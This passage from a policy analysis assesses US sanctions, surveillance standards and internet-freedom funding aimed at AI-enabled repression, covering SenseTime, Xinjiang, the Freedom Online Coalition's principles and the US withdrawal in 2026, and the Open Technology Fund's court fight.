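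Congress wrote these restrictions into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act extends them beyond China to countries including Russia and Iran. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations. The act passed almost six years after the article suggested that Congress consider a law, and it covers far more than AI for repression.

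### Effects on SenseTime and in Xinjiang

SenseTime's revenue fell from RMB4.7 billion in 2021 to RMB3.4 billion in 2023, then rose to a record RMB5.0 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The fall came after the investment ban, but a ban on owning shares does not directly reduce a company's sales, and SenseTime had already been on the Entity List for two years when the fall began. Weaker demand in China could explain much of the fall.

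SenseTime shows little sign of having run short of capital. Its equity rose by RMB3.4 billion in 2025 despite a loss of RMB1.8 billion, so about RMB5.2 billion must have come from other sources, presumably largely new shares. In the first half of 2026 it made its first profit since listing, RMB617 million. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) attributes this partly to the rising value of companies it had invested in. The company still lost RMB386 million on its own adjusted measure.

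Its business has also shifted toward generative AI, which brought in 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Computer vision, the field that includes facial recognition, brought in only 17 percent. The boom in generative AI gave every such company a reason to make this shift, so it would be wrong to credit the sanctions. Computer vision sales still grew by 14 percent, and total overseas revenue rose by 127 percent. The company does not say how much of that revenue came from surveillance.

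The Entity List's effect on supply is harder to judge. SenseTime now works with more than a dozen chip suppliers, including the Chinese firms Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon, and has built a computing cluster in Saudi Arabia with Chinese hardware. Yet it has not entirely replaced American technology. Its annual report highlights a model's speed on the A800, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and the 2026 announcement still distinguishes "domestic" from "advanced" computing. Broader US controls have also restricted sales of advanced chips to all of China since October 2022, so the switch to Chinese suppliers cannot be attributed to the Entity List alone.

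There is no good evidence that the sanctions reduced surveillance in Xinjiang. In December 2021, 17 months after sanctioning Chen, the Treasury stated that the tracking of minorities continued. China replaced Chen as party secretary later that month, but nothing shows that the sanctions were the reason. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) treats the region as a laboratory for digital authoritarianism and includes a case study of the Xinjiang branch of China Telecom, a company under the investment ban since August 2021. Surveillance might have grown faster without the penalties, but no one has measured whether it would have, or by how much.

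### Retaliation, rivalry and the case for sanctions

These results support a general warning in Jon Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), a study of how far the United States should separate its technology from China's. He argues that restrictions can harm American companies, deter more activity than intended and still fail to remove the threat. They can also prompt other countries to reduce their dependence on American technology before Washington restricts it. This is a particular problem for the Entity List, which works only while its targets need American parts and gives them a strong reason to replace those parts.

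China has also retaliated against sanctions. When the European Union, Britain and Canada joined the United States in sanctioning Xinjiang officials in March 2021, China imposed sanctions on European politicians and researchers. The European Parliament then suspended its work on an investment agreement with China. Joint sanctions are therefore possible, but they may harm allies' interests in areas unrelated to surveillance.

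Another objection is that the United States uses human rights to justify commercial rivalry. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime during a trade war, and The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020) reports suspicions that Washington's real aim was to stop China from leading in AI. The 2021 order encourages such suspicions by putting military and surveillance companies on one list. The Treasury's case against Dawning Information Industry, for example, cited both the company's support for nuclear and hypersonic weapons development and a subsidiary's computing centre in Xinjiang.

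Bateman counts opposing repression as one of nine aims of US technology restrictions, along with military advantage, economic competition and general leverage over China, and warns against treating these aims as interchangeable. Mixed aims weaken a sanction. A company that believes it is being punished for competing with American firms has little reason to give up its police contracts, because doing so might not get the sanction lifted.

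SenseTime's subsidiary did advertise its ability to recognise Uyghurs, even if Washington had mixed motives for saying so. Ziba Murat, a Uyghur American who had not heard from her mother in Xinjiang since 2018, told The Wire China that the Entity List action was "overdue". The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Welcomes Latest Magnitsky Sanctions on Perpetrators of Uyghur Genocide* (2021) also supported the sanctions on officials and the ban on investment in SenseTime.

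Supporters can also argue, as they do for export controls, that the United States should take no part in repression even if others do. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* reports that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross justified the 2019 blacklisting as a way to keep American technology from being used against minorities. Supporters can also argue that sanctions make repression more expensive, though SenseTime's brief delay in listing and later recovery suggest that the added cost was modest.

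A third defence of sanctions is that they help establish a norm against high-technology repression. The investment ban is poorly suited to this because it applies only to China's surveillance industry, not to Israeli or European companies that do the same work. The Entity List can include such companies, and in November 2021 the Commerce Department added two Israeli firms, NSO Group and Candiru, for supplying spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. Those listings are closer to what Polyakova and Meserole wanted, and to the article's proposal on suppliers, than any of the restrictions on SenseTime.

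Bateman recommends a narrower approach, in which the United States would consider tighter controls on technology sold to Xinjiang but set more achievable aims against authoritarian technology in general and rely mainly on investment in its own industries. Controls limited to Xinjiang would be easier to defend on human rights grounds alone, since the region's police run the surveillance and carry out the detentions. But they would not affect networks like the one CloudWalk agreed to build in Zimbabwe.

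## Shared standards, civil society support and circumvention tools

Export controls and sanctions target sellers of surveillance technology. The remaining proposals, for shared standards, American leadership and help for fragile democracies, concern the governments that use it, including the US government. Rules on use have an advantage over rules on sale because they can still apply after a police force has bought its cameras.

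### What a standard would have to settle

If a city's police wanted to connect their street cameras to facial recognition, a standard would have to require a legal basis, meaning a law stating who may use the system and for what. It would also need a test of necessity, so that the police could not scan every commuter to find one shoplifter, or keep the pictures for years. Someone outside the police would have to be able to inspect the records and stop the searches. Anyone the system misidentified would need redress, for instance from a court that could order the police to delete the record. Redress may be the hardest of these to provide, because people cannot complain about surveillance they do not know about.

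A legal basis and an overseer do not guarantee much by themselves. In their edited collection *Digital Repression*, Ogden and Hagen (2023) describe a scandal in Greece, where the intelligence service monitored the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis in the summer of 2020. He found out only in March 2022, from the research group Citizen Lab. The prosecutor who oversees the service had also authorised a wiretap on the leader of an opposition party, and it took reporters and outside researchers to expose the surveillance. The head of the service and a senior aide to the prime minister then resigned.

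### Two plans for a coalition

Two plans for cooperation among democracies followed the article within months. The Democratic minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote the first, *The New Big Brother* (July 2020), for Senator Robert Menendez. It recommends that the president lead a coalition of allies against China's efforts to spread technology not based on democratic values. It also recommends a strategy for getting Americans into leading posts at bodies such as the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

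Posts at the ITU matter because the agency also sets technical standards, which can help a company sell its products abroad. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies had made the only submissions on surveillance technology since 2016, and that the ITU had approved half of them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff note that Chinese firms and research institutes held eight of the 39 leadership positions in the ITU's 5G standards bodies, more than any other country. That is only a fifth of the positions, but a company doesn't need a majority if it submits the only draft. The United States regained the top post in 2023, when the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin succeeded the ITU's Chinese secretary-general.

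CNAS's *The Razor's Edge* (September 2020) focuses more on what the standard would contain. The State Department would bring together a group of democracies, modeled on Britain's proposed "D10" (the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea), to draft norms for government surveillance. The United States would then take the norms to the Open Government Partnership, whose founding members include Brazil, Indonesia and the Philippines. The aim was to win over "swing states", countries that are still mostly democratic but have begun to copy authoritarian methods.

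The CNAS plan is closer to what Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright proposed. The Senate staff treat the problem mainly as a Chinese one, and a coalition against Chinese products could leave its members' own police unrestrained. But under the CNAS plan, India would help write the norms, even though CNAS itself counts it among the swing states. Ogden and Hagen report that India carried out 109 of the 155 internet shutdowns recorded in 2020. The other members might have to accept weaker norms to keep India, the world's largest democracy, in the group.

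CNAS also makes more specific proposals than the article for setting an example at home. It wants Congress to pass a national privacy law, class biometric data as sensitive and bar federal agencies from storing personal data indefinitely. The United States still fell short, as Clearview AI, an American company, had built a facial recognition app on more than 3 billion images taken from public websites. Israel offered a better example in April 2020, when its Supreme Court stopped the internal security service from using the location data of Covid-19 patients unless parliament passed a law to protect their privacy.

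### The principles of 2023 and the American withdrawal

The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, produced the closest thing to the proposed standard. Its *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) address three kinds of abuse: internet controls that suppress rights, AI-assisted video surveillance that persistently identifies people without an appropriate legal basis, and the use of big data to target dissidents, journalists and minorities. Under the principles, governments should explain the legal basis for their surveillance, limit what they collect and how long they keep it, test their systems for discrimination and give people access to remedies. The principles also encourage governments to keep logs so that an overseer can check how officials used a system.

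Nextgov's *Guiding Principles on Spyware Emphasize Human Rights, Accountability* (2023) reports that 44 countries endorsed the principles, which appeared alongside a joint statement on export controls. The endorsers were the coalition's 36 members and eight other countries, which ICNL's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) lists. One of the eight was Ecuador, whose government had sent footage from its Chinese-built camera network to its intelligence services.

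Ecuador could sign without giving up much, because the principles are voluntary and include no way to check whether a government complies. Under them, surveillance "may incorporate principles such as lawfulness, necessity, proportionality, or reasonableness", so a government could choose reasonableness and leave out necessity. Police may use face or gait recognition where it is lawful and appropriate after "balancing the interests at stake". This repeats the article's call for a balance without specifying where the balance lies. Campaigners can still quote the text at a government that signed it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, is binding, and it bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack.

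The United States provided some of the leadership the article wanted. It took over as chair of the Freedom Online Coalition in 2023, which prompted DFRLab's *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities as it takes the helm* (2023). That autumn, the American ambassador delivered the coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023) to the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 59 countries. The statement called for safeguards on surveillance technology.

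On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties, including the Freedom Online Coalition. Formal notice followed on 10 February (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that the organisations had become "dominated by progressive ideology and detached from national interests". Komaitis's *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* (2026) calls the coalition the only alliance explicitly committed to defending human rights and openness online.

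The withdrawal changes no law, since the principles never bound the United States, and more than 40 other governments can continue to develop them. But it removes the country that the article, the Senate staff and CNAS all expected to bring the others together. The coalition has said that the United States may return. The United States also remains active in the technical bodies. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, sees its recent conduct at an ITU conference in Baku as an effort to narrow the ITU's mandate and keep broader norms out of the agency's work. If he is right, American delegates could still oppose a Chinese technical standard for cameras but would be less likely to argue there for rules on how the police use them.

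According to Lawfare, the list also included the Venice Commission and International IDEA. The Venice Commission advises governments on constitutional law, and International IDEA supports elections and democratic institutions. Both do the sort of work that the article recommended for fragile democracies.

### Laws and watchdogs in fragile democracies

In 2020 Kendall-Taylor and colleagues wrote that their own research linked digital tools to a higher risk of decline in fragile democracies. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, writing without Wright, were more careful in a chapter for Ogden and Hagen three years later, where they wrote that "less is known" about the effects in democracies but that there are indicators of harm. The 2020 article had recommended better laws, but in the chapter they wrote that research had yet to establish which laws would limit abuse, especially where a new democracy buys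 the technology for a legitimate purpose such as fighting crime.

Their argument for laws and watchdogs rests on comparisons between countries. The more democratic a country is, the less digital repression its government uses. Richer democracies also use less than poorer ones, but wealth makes no difference among dictatorships. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor infer that courts, legal systems and civil society groups hold governments back. This is plausible, but countries with strong courts also tend to have competitive elections and a free press. The comparison therefore cannot show what a new surveillance law or a grant to a watchdog would achieve in a country without those other institutions.

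Anyone who wants to influence these governments also has to understand why they buy the systems. Greitens and a research team found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese policing platforms between 2008 and 2019. These platforms combine cameras, police databases and software in a command centre. Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt one. A country's level of democracy made little difference, and the adopters included France, Germany, Laos and Saudi Arabia.

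This seems to conflict with the finding by Beraja and his coauthors that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, but the two studies measure different things. Greitens records whether a country has adopted any Chinese platform, while Beraja and his coauthors compare a country's imports of surveillance AI with its imports of other advanced technology. A rich democracy might appear in Greitens's data because of one city's project.

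The buyer is often a mayor, a provincial governor or the head of a local public safety department. They want less crime and more investment, preferably before the next election, and a ready-to-use Chinese system may suit that timetable better than the more open systems that the United States favours. Greitens therefore recommends that American diplomats talk less about China and more about the problem the buyer is trying to solve. Companies advertise falling crime in Kenya and Ecuador, but she found almost no rigorous evidence on the platforms' effects outside China. The platforms could also both reduce crime and help a government pursue its opponents.

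A competing offer would have to match deals like the one the Philippines made in 2018, when its government agreed to build a network of 12,000 cameras with Huawei and a Chinese construction company. The project aimed to cut crime by 15 percent and improve response times by 25 percent. It would cost 20.31 billion pesos, close to $400 million, and a Chinese state bank would lend 19.11 billion of it, or 94 percent. A surveillance standard offers a mayor or an interior minister nothing comparable. To address this, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff proposed a non-profit corporation that would give foreign countries cheap loans and grants to buy American digital infrastructure. CNAS wanted the U.S. government to fund surveillance products with built-in privacy protections that could be exported as an alternative to Chinese ones. American finance might win contracts away from Huawei,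 but it would protect residents only if the loans came with conditions on how the police used the equipment.

Local opposition has already had some effect. When Philippine legislators questioned the Huawei deal, the interior secretary replied that Filipinos would handle all the data. After citizens in Malta objected to facial recognition and American officials warned that data could end up in Beijing, the project's director said that Huawei would not operate the equipment and that the data would stay in Malta. Both promises address Chinese access to the data but would not stop a country's own police from misusing it, which is the danger that concerned Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright. Watchdogs in Belgrade came closer to that concern when they asked whether Huawei's cameras complied with Serbian privacy law.

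"The Digital Dictators" recommends that the United States support groups like these, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff proposed a Digital Rights Promotion Fund for them. Greitens likewise suggested using American foreign aid to help weak democracies write legal safeguards. Such aid has become much harder to provide since 2025, when the United States closed its Agency for International Development, which had paid for much of the country's support for democracy abroad.

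### What circumvention tools can do

Circumvention tools, which the article left out, were already part of the wider American debate. When a government orders internet providers to block a news site, they refuse to connect customers to its address. A virtual private network gets around the block by encrypting the customer's request and sending it to a server abroad, which fetches the page and sends it back. The provider can see only the connection to that server. Censors respond by finding and blocking the servers or learning to recognise the encrypted traffic, so developers have to keep changing the tools.

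Circumvention tools do not protect people from surveillance cameras or hide what they post under their own names on a platform that the police can read. In a full shutdown, a user's request cannot leave the country. According to Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's chapter, dictatorships as of 2019 relied most on monitoring social media, then on filtering the internet, and least on shutting down the internet or social media. Circumvention tools therefore work best against filtering, the second most common method, and only partly against monitoring, the most common.

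Circumvention tools also work only if people want to read what the censors block. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students free access to a circumvention tool and followed their reading and opinions for 18 months. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers gave another group free access and also encouraged them to read foreign news for a few months, including through quizzes with rewards for correct answers. These students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They learned more about censored events and came to trust the government less.

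The students passed on little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculated that, with demand and sharing so low, Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people gained access to the open internet. Their experiment ended in 2017 and covered students in one city in ordinary times. Demand could well be higher during a crisis, when people need news urgently. Still, the results suggest that money spent only on making the tools available may change less than its supporters hope.

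### American funding, from the dispute of 2020 to late 2026

Much of the American money for these tools passes through the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit financed by grants from the US Agency for Global Media, the parent agency of Voice of America. The fund supports software developers who work against censorship and surveillance. In 2020 an appointee of President Trump took over the agency, and the fund's money stopped. More than 500 organisations, including the software platform GitHub (2020), asked Congress to keep supporting the fund. Schifrin (2021) reported in *Censorship funding fight symbol of turmoil in Trump's sphere* that the money arrived in February 2021, after Trump had left office.

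Congress meanwhile gave the fund firmer legal protection. The Senate staff had backed a bill to authorise it, sponsored by two Democrats and two Republicans, and the defence act for 2021 gave the fund a mandate to advance press freedom and unrestricted internet access in repressive countries. The law now names the fund as a grantee, and the Open Technology Fund's *Complaint* (2025) relied on this when the next dispute reached court.

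That dispute began on 15 March 2025, when the agency ended the fund's grant. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake* describes the case that followed. The fund sued within five days, and the agency restored the grant just before the first hearing, then withheld the payments for April, May and June. In June a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, ordered the agency to pay. In November he had to issue a second order, for nearly $20 million from the 2025 budget, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency’s Payments* (2025). In March 2026 he ruled that the fund must receive $43.5 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026) reports. The government dropped its appeal in April, and by late July the fund had received its full appropriation for 2025.

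The victory covered only part of the American programme. The Guardian's *US funding for global internet freedom ‘effectively gutted’* (2026) puts US spending on internet freedom at $94 million in 2024 and well over $500 million over the past decade. The Open Technology Fund directs about half of the money, and government offices handled most of the rest. In 2025, many staff in those offices resigned or lost their jobs, and the main grant-making office paid out nothing all year. Many of the offices' programmes also ended for good, and no court order has restored them.

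For 2026, Congress set aside $40.5 million for the fund, $3 million less than the sum at issue in court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund* argues for renewed funding in 2027 and warns that the parent agency's future is uncertain. The think tank wants Congress to require notice before anyone pauses or transfers the fund's money. It also wants the agency to publish the measurable results of American internet freedom programmes, including whom they reach and how.
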